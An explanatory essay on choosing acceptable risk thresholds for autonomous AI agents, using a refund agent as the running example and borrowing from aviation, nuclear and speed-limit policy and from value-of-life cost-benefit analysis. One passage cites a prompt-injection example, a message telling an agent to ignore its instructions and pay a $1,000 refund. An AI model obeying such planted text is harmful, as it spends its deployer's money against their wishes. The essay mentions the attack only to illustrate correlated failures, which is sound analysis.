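# How acceptable risk thresholds for autonomous AI agents should be chosen, and by whom

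## What a risk threshold is, and why an AI agent needs one

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, with little supervision. An online shop might use one to read customers' email, look up their orders, write replies and pay refunds. Sooner or later the agent will pay a refund that the shop does not owe, refuse one that it does, or send somebody's details to the wrong person. A risk threshold is a stated limit on how much estimated risk of such errors is acceptable. A shop that never states a threshold still chooses how much risk to accept when somebody decides what the agent may do without asking.

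OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses the example of an order-management agent with one tool that tracks orders and another that starts refunds. OpenAI advises builders to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it only reads data or also changes it, whether its actions can be undone, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. It also advises that a person should handle order cancellations, large refunds and payments "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". The builder has to decide what counts as a large refund and how much confidence is enough.

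Suppose the shop lets the agent pay refunds of up to $50 on its own. In a year the agent pays 20,000 refunds and gets 1 in 100 wrong, and the shop loses an average of $30 on each of those 200 mistakes, or $6,000 in total. Whoever set the $50 limit accepted that loss, whether or not anyone calculated it. A $200 limit would have meant accepting a larger loss. With a limit of $0, every request would go to an employee, who would also make mistakes and would have to read 20,000 emails while customers wait.

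The refund limit is one of several possible settings. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a range of them. At the strictest setting, a person approves every action. Under looser settings, a person approves only significant steps, or only critical ones such as a payment above a preset amount. At the loosest, nobody approves anything, though someone may audit the record afterwards. Each looser setting saves labour but removes a chance to catch a mistake. IMDA notes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, so a busy deployer cannot rely on the strictest setting.

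These settings also do not loosen automatically as models improve. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before each action. If the shop raises its refund limit after a model upgrade, someone there has decided to accept a different level of risk.

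### The parties and the terms

The developer is the company that trains the model the agent runs on. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions, here the shop. The user is whoever asks the agent for something, here the customer who writes in. (*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also counts other AI agents as users, so a customer's own shopping assistant would qualify.) A third party is someone who did not make, deploy or use the agent but could be harmed by its actions. For example, if a man pretends to have bought a gift and persuades the agent to tell him where the shop delivered it, the woman who received the gift is a third party, because she has never dealt with the shop.

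That mistake is very different from a wrong $30 refund. Wrong refunds are frequent and cost little, and the loss falls on the shop, which chose the settings and keeps the savings. The disclosure is rare but could be serious, can't be undone, and harms someone who had no say. IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that determine how severe an agent's mistakes are. An agent can rebook a meeting it booked wrongly, but it can't recall an email sent to an outsider.

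The usual definition of risk includes both differences. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. Benefits are not part of the definition and matter only when someone chooses what level of risk to accept. A threshold can be one pair of likelihood and severity or several. The shop might allow 300 wrong refunds a year of up to $50 each, and one disclosure of a home address in ten years. It always compares these limits with an estimate, drawn from past errors, tests or expert judgement, so the comparison is no more reliable than the estimate.

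Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that an actor is prepared to accept, whether or not anyone has written it down. The shop's $6,000 a year was a tolerance, and would become a threshold if the owner put it in a policy. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with inherent risk, the level before any safeguards. For the shop, inherent risk is the risk from an agent with no refund limit, no filter on incoming email and no reviewer. A threshold for a working agent should limit the residual risk, which is what remains with all three in place.

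Companies that develop the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack, that triggers safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks. Companies use it because evaluators can test what a model can do more easily than they can estimate the harm that will follow. Koessler and colleagues call direct estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable", and they recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

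Capability is a poor stand-in for risk in the case of the refund agent. Two shops can rent the same model, but one caps refunds at $50 while the other allows $5,000 and gives the agent access to its whole address book. Any test of the model's ability gives the same result for both. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the context that determines how likely and how bad it is. The deployer supplies much of that context by choosing the agent's tools and permissions, so a limit on the model cannot replace a limit on what the agent does.

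### Harm per what?

The same agent's risk can be stated per action, per year or per task. An agent that takes one harmful action in every 10,000 takes 1,000 a year if it performs 10 million actions. If answering a complaint takes twenty actions, the agent acts harmfully in about one complaint in 500. A deployer who wants approval has a reason to quote the per-action rate, because it sounds smallest. A per-action limit also lets total harm grow with the number of actions, which a yearly limit would not.

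Civil aviation has had to be exact about this. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, sorts failures of an aircraft's systems by the severity of their effects and demands a lower probability for each worse class. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large aircraft, contains these values:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight-hour |
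|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress among passengers, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

British officials derived the last figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of these, so they allowed one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance by a hundred. This set the limit for each catastrophic failure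 condition at one per billion flight-hours.

The FAA requires more than meeting the number. A design that meets it is still unacceptable if experience indicates that the failure can happen. As a rule, no single fault, however improbable, may lead to catastrophe. The agency also states that the values are not its goals for accident rates.

Comparisons between industries easily go wrong when the units differ. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, gives the American rule for nuclear plants, which requires operators to show that the risk of core damage stays below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. That limit looks lax beside one in a billion because it covers a whole year and all causes of core damage together. A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit is roughly 1 in 88 million per hour. The Concorde allowance for all catastrophic system failures together was 1 in 10 million per hour.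 Per hour, the nuclear rule is almost nine times stricter, though the harms differ, since a damaged core need not kill anyone.

The shop can make the same error. If it recognises fifty kinds of mistake and allows each one once in 10,000 actions, it allows one mistake in every 200 actions overall.

### Accepting an option

Even a limit with a clear unit needs a reason for accepting that level. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argued that the question of what risk is acceptable, as usually put, has no answer. It treated acceptable-risk problems as decisions between alternatives, where the choice depends on which alternatives, values and beliefs people consider. People accept an option with all its benefits and drawbacks, including its risk, rather than accepting a risk by itself. The argument became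 widely known through the group's book *Acceptable Risk* (1981).

The same risk can be easy or hard to defend, depending on the alternatives. If employees doing the same work as the shop's agent made 300 wrong refunds a year, compared with its 200, and took three days to reply, the agent would look like a good choice. But if a cheap automatic check against delivery records would catch half of the agent's errors, the same 200 would be hard to defend.

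Fischhoff and colleagues write that there is "no single all-purpose number" for a society's acceptable risk. For example, Behrens and Özcan report that France's limit for nuclear reactor core damage is ten times lower than that of the United States, though the two countries use much the same technology. Copying a figure from aviation therefore can't settle what an AI agent that handles refunds may do.

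Written thresholds can still be useful. Airliners are similar to one another, as are their benefits and the ways their makers can prevent failures, so one number can apply to many designs. Such a threshold records a choice that somebody has already made among the available options. It goes out of date when those options change, as they often do for agents.

Fischhoff and colleagues also thought that how a problem is defined controls many of these decisions. If the shop's manager lists only "agent" and "no agent", the cheap check is never discussed. The woman whose address leaked may be left out too, since a list of costs and benefits to the shop doesn't include her. They concluded that even choosing a decision method is political and sends "a distinct message about who should rule and what should matter".

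### Why compare agents with roads?

Road authorities have faced this kind of choice for about a century. They can set a speed limit at almost any number, much as the shop can with its refund limit. A higher speed saves a little time for nearly everyone on the road, and for people waiting for deliveries who never drive on it. It also kills a few people, some of them on foot, and nobody can know beforehand who they will be. No country holds all its traffic to walking pace, so every country tolerates some deaths for the sake of travel time. Authorities have used several different rules to set their limits, and the results are on record. An agent's permissions involve a similar trade-off between quicker, cheaper service for all the shop's customers and an occasional serious harm to one person.

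The comparison could fail in three ways, one of which is that the failure rate may not be known. Police and hospitals have counted road casualties for decades, and researchers can relate the counts to speed, but an agent's deployer usually has some test results and a short record. To be 95 percent confident that the harmful-action rate is below 1 in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 actions in a row without a harmful one, under conditions like those the agent will meet, and someone would have to check them all.

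Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, whereas drivers mostly make theirs independently. Suppose 1,000 shops run agents on the same model, each agent takes 10,000 actions a year, and 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. If the errors are independent, there will be about 1,000 harmful actions a year, and almost always between 900 and 1,100. But suppose the errors all stem from one flaw, such as a form of words that makes the model pay any refund. OpenAI's guide gives an example of this type of attack, a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. The long-run average could be the same, but with nine years with no harmful actions and a tenth in which 10,000 wrong payments go out before anyone finds the cause. The FAA warns aircraft engineers that probability estimates often assume independent failures where "such independence may not exist in the practical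 sense", and it calls for specific studies of whether failures are independent.

A speed limit can stand for decades because drivers' reflexes hardly change and the stock of cars turns over slowly. The abilities of AI models change within months, which Ziosi and colleagues give as a reason there is no stable scientific consensus on managing their risks. The deployer can also change the model. OpenAI recommends building an agent with the most capable model first and then trying smaller ones to save money and time. After either kind of change, the agent may no longer have the error rate that made the $50 limit tolerable.

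Any agent that acts without approval at every step raises three questions: what level of risk is acceptable, who should choose it, and who should bear the harm that still occurs. The shop in effect answered all three on one settings page. The level of risk is whatever the permissions happen to allow, the shop chose those permissions, and the woman whose address went to a stranger bears the worst of the harm.

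## Speed limits set from how fast people already drive

State laws in the United States set default speed limits for whole classes of road, such as 65 mph on rural freeways. When residents or officials ask for a different limit on a particular stretch, engineers study it, usually starting by measuring how fast people already drive there. In these studies, engineers have given the most weight to the 85th-percentile speed, the speed at or below which 85 percent of freely moving vehicles travel. An authority that bases a limit on this speed leaves the choice of an acceptable risk largely to drivers as a group.

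### From a survey to a sign

The National Academies' *Posted Speed Limit Setting Procedure and Tool* (2021), a guide for engineers, describes how to measure drivers' speeds. The engineer uses a radar gun or sensors on the road surface, on a dry day outside rush hour. The spot should be about half a mile from any traffic signal and away from stop signs, driveways and bus stops. The engineer counts only vehicles with a clear road ahead, because a car stuck behind a truck may be going slower than its driver would choose.

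Suppose an engineer measures 200 vehicles on a suburban road with a 35 mph limit. The next step is to work out what share of them travelled at or below each speed:

| Speed (mph) | Vehicles at or below it | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 5% |
| 35 | 54 | 27% |
| 38 | 100 | 50% |
| 40 | 130 | 65% |
| 43 | 170 | 85% |
| 45 | 184 | 92% |
| 50 | 197 | 98.5% |
| 55 | 200 | 100% |

The engineer plots these shares as a rising curve and reads off the speed at 85 percent, which is 43 mph. US signs show only multiples of 5, and until 2023 federal guidance was to post a limit within 5 mph of the 85th percentile, so either 40 or 45 fit that guidance. Caltrans, California's transport department, describes a state law under which engineers round the surveyed figure to the nearest 5 mph, which here gives 45.

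The new, higher limit reduces the number of speeding drivers from 146 of the 200 to 16, but the 130 who now comply haven't slowed down. The new limit was also calculated without any information about crashes.

### The evidence for trusting drivers

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the reasoning behind the rule in a 2017 study, *Reducing Speeding-Related Crashes Involving Passenger Vehicles*. The rule assumes that most drivers can judge the right speed for the weather, traffic and road, and do drive at a reasonable speed, which would make the fastest 15 percent imprudent. The National Academies list other arguments for the rule, including that it keeps traffic moving at a uniform speed and that police can fairly ticket a small minority.

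Engineers were using the 85th percentile as early as the 1940s, before the research they most often cite for it. Solomon (1964), in *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle*, compared the speeds of nearly 10,000 drivers who had crashed with those of 290,000 drivers on the same 600 miles of highway in eleven states. Hidden instruments recorded the speeds of the ordinary traffic. He used these records and traffic counts to estimate how many miles people drove at each speed, then divided the number of drivers who crashed at that speed by those miles. At 50 mph, for example, 911 drivers crashed in 715 million vehicle-miles, a rate of 127 per 100 million.

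Crash rates were highest at very low speeds, lowest at about the average speed of traffic, and higher again at very high speeds. Solomon concluded that the further a driver's speed was from the average, the greater the chance of a crash.

This finding supports the rule less than it seems to, because the safest speed depends on the average speed of traffic. In Solomon's example, a driver doing 40 mph is in more danger than others where traffic averages 60, but is at the safest speed where traffic averages 40. The curve is therefore a reason for drivers to keep to similar speeds, but not for an authority to prefer 60 to 40 for all of them. Solomon also found that crashes became more severe as speed rose, which favours the lower speed.

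The curve also has problems. The Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998) notes that police, drivers or witnesses estimated the speeds of the crashed vehicles. About a fifth of Solomon's accident reports had no estimate, and he filled the gaps from other characteristics of the driver and vehicle. Many of the slow vehicles in the crashes had probably been slowing to turn, whereas he had measured ordinary traffic away from junctions. That would make slow driving look more dangerous than it is.

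Researchers in Indiana tested this with trained crash investigators and sensors in the road. Turning vehicles were involved in 44 percent of the crashes they studied. When they excluded those crashes, risk hardly varied among vehicles within 15 mph of the average speed, though it was still about six times the average for vehicles going much faster or slower. A later Australian study reconstructed the speeds of more than 150 cars in injury crashes on roads with a limit of 60 km/h (37 mph). Risk was lowest near or below the median speed and rose steeply above it, and the study found no sign that slow drivers were in extra danger.

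Some later research supports Solomon's conclusion. Ezra Hauer showed mathematically in 1971 that drivers at the median speed have the fewest encounters with other vehicles, counting both those they overtake and those that overtake them. But in 1996 only 5 percent of fatal US crashes involved two or more vehicles travelling in the same direction, so such encounters can explain few of the deaths. More recent research for the National Academies, on urban and suburban roads, found the fewest crashes where the operating speed was within 5 mph of the average. The researchers therefore recommended that engineers also consider the median, which on the invented road is 38 mph.

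All of this evidence shows that driving far faster than other traffic is dangerous. None of it establishes that limits should be set at the 85th percentile speed, and the NTSB found no strong evidence that this is the safest speed on all types of road.

### Higher limits, higher speeds

The NTSB also found that when an authority raises a limit to match the 85th percentile, people tend to drive faster, which can raise the 85th percentile measured in the next survey. One reason, according to the National Academies, is that many drivers expect the police to tolerate a few miles per hour over the limit, so they drive slightly above whatever limit is posted.

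When Utah raised the limit on some rural interstates from 75 to 80 mph, average car speeds there rose by 3.1 mph. Cars were 122 percent more likely to exceed 80 than researchers would have expected without the change. Speeds also rose by 2.6 mph at three nearby places where the limit was still 75. Drivers who get used to a high speed tend to underestimate their speed afterwards, which may be why speeds rose there too.

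Speeds usually rise by less than the limit does, so the process slows down, but the total increase can still be large. In Utah, the average speed rose by about 0.6 mph for each 1 mph added to the limit. If drivers on the invented suburban road responded equally strongly, raising the limit from 35 to 45 mph would raise the 85th percentile speed from 43 to 49. The next survey would then justify a limit of 50, which would raise the 85th percentile to about 52. That rounds to 50 at the nearest 5 mph, so the limit would stop rising. Following the rule at each step would have raised the limit from 35 to 50 without anyone having to decide that 50 was acceptable on that road.

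### What the United States changed

The NTSB made two recommendations to FHWA, which publishes the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the national standard for road signs and markings. The edition then in force listed crash history and pedestrian activity only as optional factors in setting speed limits. The NTSB asked FHWA to make these factors mandatory, require a check with software that accounts for crash records, and remove the advice to set limits within 5 mph of the 85th-percentile speed. It also asked FHWA to adopt an approach for urban roads based on the impacts a human body can survive.

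FHWA went part of the way. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), published that December, names six factors that engineers should consider:

- the road's surroundings, including its facilities for pedestrians and cyclists
- its physical characteristics, such as lane width and sight distance
- its geographic context, such as a town centre or open country
- at least twelve months of crash records
- the distribution of speeds, including the median as well as the 85th percentile
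- trends in earlier speed surveys

On urban and suburban arterials (the main through-roads of built-up areas) and on rural highways that serve as a town's main street, engineers should not use the 85th-percentile speed without considering all six factors.

The 5 mph guidance still applies to freeways, expressways and rural highways outside built-up areas, but only if engineers have considered the other factors and found that they don't justify a different limit. Engineers must also have considered, as far as practicable, whether road changes or more enforcement would lower speeds. A revised manual, dated December 2025, took effect on March 5, 2026. FHWA's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), the rule that adopted it, describes the changes as technical corrections with "no substantive impact". *Setting Speed Limits*, a guide from the Institute of Transportation Engineers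 (ITE), also lists both conditions as current guidance.

Most of what the NTSB wanted to make compulsory is therefore only advice. Engineers are required to consider the context of the road ("shall"), but considering the six factors is only recommended ("should"), and the software is optional. Streetsblog's *Feds, Advocates Talk About What's In The New MUTCD (And What Isn't)!* (2023) reported that some safety advocates expected engineers to work much as before. Some states have since changed their approach. Murphy's *More states are moving away from the 85th percentile rule* cites Ohio, which now weighs walking, cycling and land use. Pennsylvania's official form now has a space for the median speed, according to PennDOT's *Speed Limit Policy Update*. Whether these changes lower speed limits depends on how engineers use the extra information.

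### The people the survey leaves out

A speed survey of 200 vehicles records the speeds drivers choose but leaves out pedestrians, who have more to lose in a collision than anyone in those vehicles. The NTSB cites European estimates that a pedestrian hit by a car has a 5 percent risk of death at 20 mph, 45 percent at 30 mph and 85 percent at 40 mph. A driver who hits a pedestrian at 40 mph will probably escape serious injury. Even drivers who judge their own risk perfectly may therefore choose a speed that is much too dangerous for pedestrians.

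A larger sample would not help, since it would only contain more drivers. Survey instructions also keep engineers away from junctions, driveways and bus stops, where pedestrians are most likely to be. *Speed Limit Setting Handbook* (Schroeder, Neuner and colleagues, 2025) adds that children, older people and disabled people walk at different speeds and do not all tolerate the same risk.

In 2014, speeding-related crashes in the United States killed 314 pedestrians and 46 cyclists. Of these, 275 died in urban areas, where the new manual gives more cautious guidance on the 85th percentile. The other 85 died elsewhere, on the kinds of road where the 5 mph guidance remains. Under a later California law, as Caltrans summarises it, engineers should give more consideration to vulnerable groups of pedestrians.

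City governments, which might represent these people, often have no power over the limit. The NTSB estimated that 49 percent of speeding-related fatal crashes in US cities in 2015 happened on state-run roads. City officials told the agency that state policies emphasising the 85th percentile made it hard to get lower limits.

The survey may not capture what drivers themselves want, either. A person who speeds when late for work may still want a lower limit on the street where her children play. In a national poll from 2015, 89 percent of drivers called it unacceptable to exceed the limit by 10 mph on a residential street, and 45 percent admitted doing so in the past month. Economists call what people say they want a stated preference, and what their behavior suggests they want a revealed preference. The 85th percentile reflects only revealed preferences.

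### Would drivers ignore a lower limit?

Engineers who defend the rule reply that a limit far below actual speeds will not work. FHWA's *Engineering Speed Limits* advises setting limits that most drivers find reasonable, and using other measures to slow traffic before setting a lower limit. On the invented road, almost three quarters of drivers were already breaking the 35 mph limit, more than any police force could stop.

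In 2017, Boston cut its default speed limit from 30 to 25 mph. The National Cooperative Highway Research Program's *Development of a Posted Speed Limit Setting Procedure and Tool* describes a study that compared 50 sites there with 50 in Providence, where the limit did not change. Average speed in Boston fell by only 0.3 percent, much as the engineers would have predicted, but the odds of a vehicle exceeding 35 mph fell by 29.3 percent. That drop matters a great deal to pedestrians, and an engineer who looked only at the average or the 85th percentile would have missed it.

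So a new sign has little effect on the typical driver's speed, though it can slow the fastest drivers. The authority need not raise the limit to match the traffic, because it can also slow drivers by narrowing the lanes, adding speed humps or installing cameras. ITE recommends reviewing the road when people drive faster on it than they should. The 85th percentile speed helps show how much more the authority must do to bring speeds down. It can show that 35 mph will be hard to achieve on a wide, straight road, but not whether 35 mph is the right speed for the people who live beside it.

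### The same rule for an AI agent

A deployer who sets an agent's permissions by what people usually approve is using the operating-speed rule. Suppose the online shop starts its agent with a refund limit of $0, so the agent must ask an employee to approve each refund. After three months the employees have approved 1,000 refunds. The manager finds that 850 of them were for $80 or less and lets the agent refund up to $80 on its own. A software company could do the same for a coding agent by no longer requiring approval for any type of command that its programmers nearly always approve.

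Much of the case for the rule applies here too. The employees know the shop's customers, and a prompt they almost always approve wastes their time. If they get too many prompts, they may start approving them without reading, just as drivers ignore a limit that seems too low.

The assumption that people act prudently is harder to defend. A driver can see the road and may die if he misjudges it. An employee sees only a short summary of a refund, loses nothing personally if it is wrong, and may never find out. The manager can't tell from the log which approvals came from someone who checked the order and which came from someone too busy to check.

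Solomon's method would work better for the manager than the percentile. She could have someone check a random sample of past refunds and calculate the share that were wrong at each amount. The log contains the exact size of every refund, so she would avoid the problem Solomon had with estimated speeds. If refunds between $60 and $80 were wrong four times as often as smaller ones, that would be a reason to set the limit at $60, whatever employees had been approving.

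The feedback loop could appear here too. Once the agent pays claims of up to $80 without asking, some customers will notice and claim more. Employees who now see only larger requests may come to regard $100 as ordinary. If the manager repeats her exercise after a year and counts the automatic payments as approved, the 85th percentile might be $95. She would then raise the limit based on payments that nobody had checked. Loosening one permission may also affect how people treat others, much as driving got faster at the Utah sites where the limit hadn't changed. A programmer who has stopped checking an agent's file edits might become more willing to approve its requests to send data over the network. A deployer could look for this by comparing approval rates for one type of action before and after loosening the permissions for another.

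A log of employees' approvals leaves out third parties, just as a survey of drivers' speeds leaves out pedestrians. The woman whose address the agent gave to a stranger was never asked to approve it, and keeping the log for longer would not add her opinion. The same is true of anyone who receives an email the agent should not have sent, or whose details are in a file it shares. Employees could approve 99 percent of such actions even if almost all the remaining danger fell on people outside the shop.

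FHWA's distinction between types of road suggests that relying on approval records is most defensible when the person approving would bear the harm and could undo it, as when an agent tidies a programmer's own files and keeps a backup. Actions that affect outsiders, such as sending messages or disclosing addresses, are more like driving on a town's main street. The deployer needs evidence about the harm to those outsiders before it lets the agent act alone, even if its employees have approved every such request so far.

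## Speed limits set by weighing deaths against time

Setting a speed limit by cost-benefit analysis requires an estimate of how many people the limit will kill, which engineers don't need when they set it from the 85th-percentile speed. Analysts predict how many hours a higher limit would save and how many more people would die, then convert both into money, which requires someone to choose a monetary value for a death. They recommend the higher limit if the hours saved are worth more than the lives lost. They can include pedestrians and people who live beside the road, whom a speed survey leaves out.

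### What $14.2 million means

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year. On average, one will die. If each would pay $142 to remove the hazard, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) uses $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date, gives $9.1 million for 2012. The figure rises with prices and real incomes.

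The value of a statistical life (VSL) measures how much money people will trade for small changes in their risk of death. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death has a VSL of $14.2 million, but would not agree to be killed for that amount.

Economists often estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more, the workers who take it are accepting $1,000 for that risk, which implies a VSL of $10 million. Real jobs are harder to compare, because dangerous work may also be dirty or highly skilled, it may attract people who mind danger less, and some workers don't know how dangerous it is.

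The other method is to ask people in a survey what they would pay for something like a safer car. Researchers can describe the exact risk and ask about risks that no job involves, such as a risk to one's child. However, the answers are stated rather than revealed preferences, since nobody has to hand over the money. Many people also give much the same answer whether the risk reduction is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, so the smaller reduction implies a VSL about ten times as high. The two methods often cover different people and different deaths as well. The first covers workers in dangerous trades, while surveys ask members of the public about cancer or car crashes.

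Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (van Benthem, 2015) cites a review of 49 studies that found a mean of about $7 million and a standard deviation of $5.6 million. Government agencies also use different values. Britain's Health and Safety Executive used about £1.65 million for 2008, or roughly $3 million at that year's exchange rate, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. In February 2008, the US Department of Transportation raised its figure from $3.0 million to $5.8 million. In *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008), the department called the old value "seriously out of date" and told analysts to repeat their calculations with $3.2 million and $8.4 million.

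### The trade forty states accepted

Legislators who raise a speed limit accept deaths in exchange for time, so their decisions are another source of evidence. From 1974, federal law held every state to 55 mph, at first to save fuel. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph, but only on rural interstates, and forty states did. In *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) calculated how much time those states gained for each extra death.

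Drivers slow down where a road is dangerous, so the raw records show almost no connection between speed and deaths. The economists needed speeds to change for some reason other than danger, and the new law provided one. Their companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), uses 21 of the states that raised the limit, for which they had good records from 1982 to 1993. It compares rural interstates there with those in seven states that stayed at 55 mph, and also with urban interstates and other main rural roads, where the limit could not rise. Bad weather or a campaign against drunk driving would also affect a state's other roads, so the economists could separate its effect from that of the new limit.

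Speeds rose by about 4 percent, or 2.5 mph, and fatality rates by roughly 35 percent. Before the change, people in the adopting states spent about 1.18 million hours on rural interstates for each death there. Driving 4 percent faster saves about 45,000 of those hours, while a 35 percent rise in deaths adds about a third of a death. That works out to roughly 130,000 hours saved per extra death, close to the economists' estimate of 125,000. They valued each hour at the average wage of $12.33, which gives $1.54 million per death in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third.

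That figure is an upper bound on the VSL of the states that accepted the trade. They gave up a life for each $1.54 million of time saved, so they valued a life at no more than that and possibly at much less, just as someone who sells a bicycle for $100 may have valued it at only $20. The argument assumes that legislators knew the terms and chose as a typical voter would have. Ashenfelter and Greenstone think they did, because a widely circulated report had set out the evidence in 1984, and none of the states later went back to 55 mph.

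USDOT valued a statistical life at $2.5 million in 1993 and $3.0 million by 2002. At $2.5 million, the new limit had to save about 203,000 hours to justify each death. It saved 125,000, so the states' decision failed the federal government's own standard. The tradeoff also looks poor when measured only in time, because 125,000 hours is about 14 years, counting all 24 hours of each day, while a 40-year-old who dies in a crash loses roughly 40 years of life.

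The economists also used their data to show how published VSLs can come out too high. Their estimates for individual states ranged from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, a spread that chance could explain. The weighted average for all 21 states was $1.14 million, but the only three statistically significant estimates averaged $2.31 million. If each state had been a separate study and journals had published only the significant results, the published average would have been about twice the full average.

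Van Benthem studied the same change in California, Oregon and Washington, using hourly speed measurements and records of individual crashes, and counted many more of its costs. If deaths in crashes were the only cost, the higher limit would be justified for any VSL up to $5.08 million in 2006 dollars, which is within the usual range. Adding injuries, fuel, climate damage and harm to infants and fetuses from exhaust fumes lowered that maximum to $1.96 million. Including harm to adults' health, which is harder to estimate, lowered it to $0.87 million. He concluded that the social costs of the higher limit were two to seven times its benefits, and that the best limit was slightly below 55 mph.

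By contrast, individual drivers with a VSL of up to $6.02 million gained by going faster, because other people bore much of the harm. The gap between that figure and $0.87 million roughly indicates how much harm to others the 85th-percentile rule leaves out.

### How many hours per death?

An authority can also divide the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the value of an hour to work out how many hours a higher limit must save to make up for one extra death. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation for applicants for road grants, uses a VSL of $13.7 million and $21.80 for an hour, both in 2024 dollars. At those values, a higher limit would have to save about 628,000 hours for each extra death.

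It depends on whose time the limit saves. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* sets the value of an hour as a percentage of hourly income, and the percentage varies with the purpose and length of the trip. With the federal values that Caltrans (2026) lists, the results are:

| Type of travel | Value of an hour | Hours needed per extra death |
|---|---|---|
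| Local personal trips | $21.80 | 628,000 |
| Personal trips between cities | $28.20 | 486,000 |
| Business trips | $37.20 | 368,000 |

Even the lowest of these is about three times what the states got in 1987.

On an invented ten-mile stretch of freeway, 10 million cars travel each year with an average of 1.52 people in each. Raising the average speed from 60 to 62.5 mph saves each person 24 seconds, or about 101,000 hours a year in total. At 628,000 hours per death, the higher limit is worthwhile only if it causes no more than one extra death every six years or so. Analysts count the 24 seconds even though some people doubt it is worth anything, since nobody can do much with it. If a few seconds counted for nothing, an authority could impose a long delay by adding it a few seconds at a time, and the analysis would show no loss.

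The balance between deaths and time can also differ between roads with the same limit. *Benefits and costs of the 55 mph speed limit*, an analysis of the former national limit, found that saving a life by holding traffic to 55 mph cost much more on rural interstates than on other roads. If a legislature had to relax the limit somewhere, the case for doing so was therefore strongest on rural interstates.

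### The British version, weighted towards safety

A precaution that costs slightly more than its benefit fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but British law can still require employers to take it. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires them to reduce risks "so far as reasonably practicable", which the Health and Safety Executive treats as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under this test, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

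HSE's guidance for inspectors of major chemical sites, since withdrawn, discussed how large the disproportion between cost and benefit must be. It used a minimum cost-to-benefit ratio of 1 and mentioned a suggested maximum of 10, with higher ratios where the existing risk is higher. Suppose a valve would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths over a plant's lifetime. At £1.65 million per death, the benefit is £330,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would require the valve only if it cost less than that. At a ratio of 10, the plant must fit it at any cost up to £3.3 million.

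The operator bears the burden of proof and must answer "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" HSE also expects every site to follow established good practice, whatever its estimated risk.

HSE combines this duty with three bands of risk to any one person. Risktec, a risk consultancy, gives the boundaries that hazardous industries generally use:

| Band | Yearly chance of death for one person | What the operator must do |
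|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the other two bands | Take further precautions unless the cost is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Follow up-to-date good practice |

The upper boundary in the British rule protects the people most exposed, because a risk above it is intolerable however many people benefit. A plain cost-benefit test has no such limit, so a large enough gain to everyone else can justify almost any danger to one person.

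According to Risktec, HSE first set the boundary at 1 in 1,000 because that was close to the risk that miners, quarry and demolition workers and deep-sea fishermen already ran. The figure did not come from a calculation of costs and benefits. This resembles setting a speed limit from the speeds people already drive. Risktec considers the figure lenient for oil and gas plants. The document that introduced the bands, now kept by the nuclear regulator, ONR, allows the limits to differ between industries.

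### Objections to pricing lives

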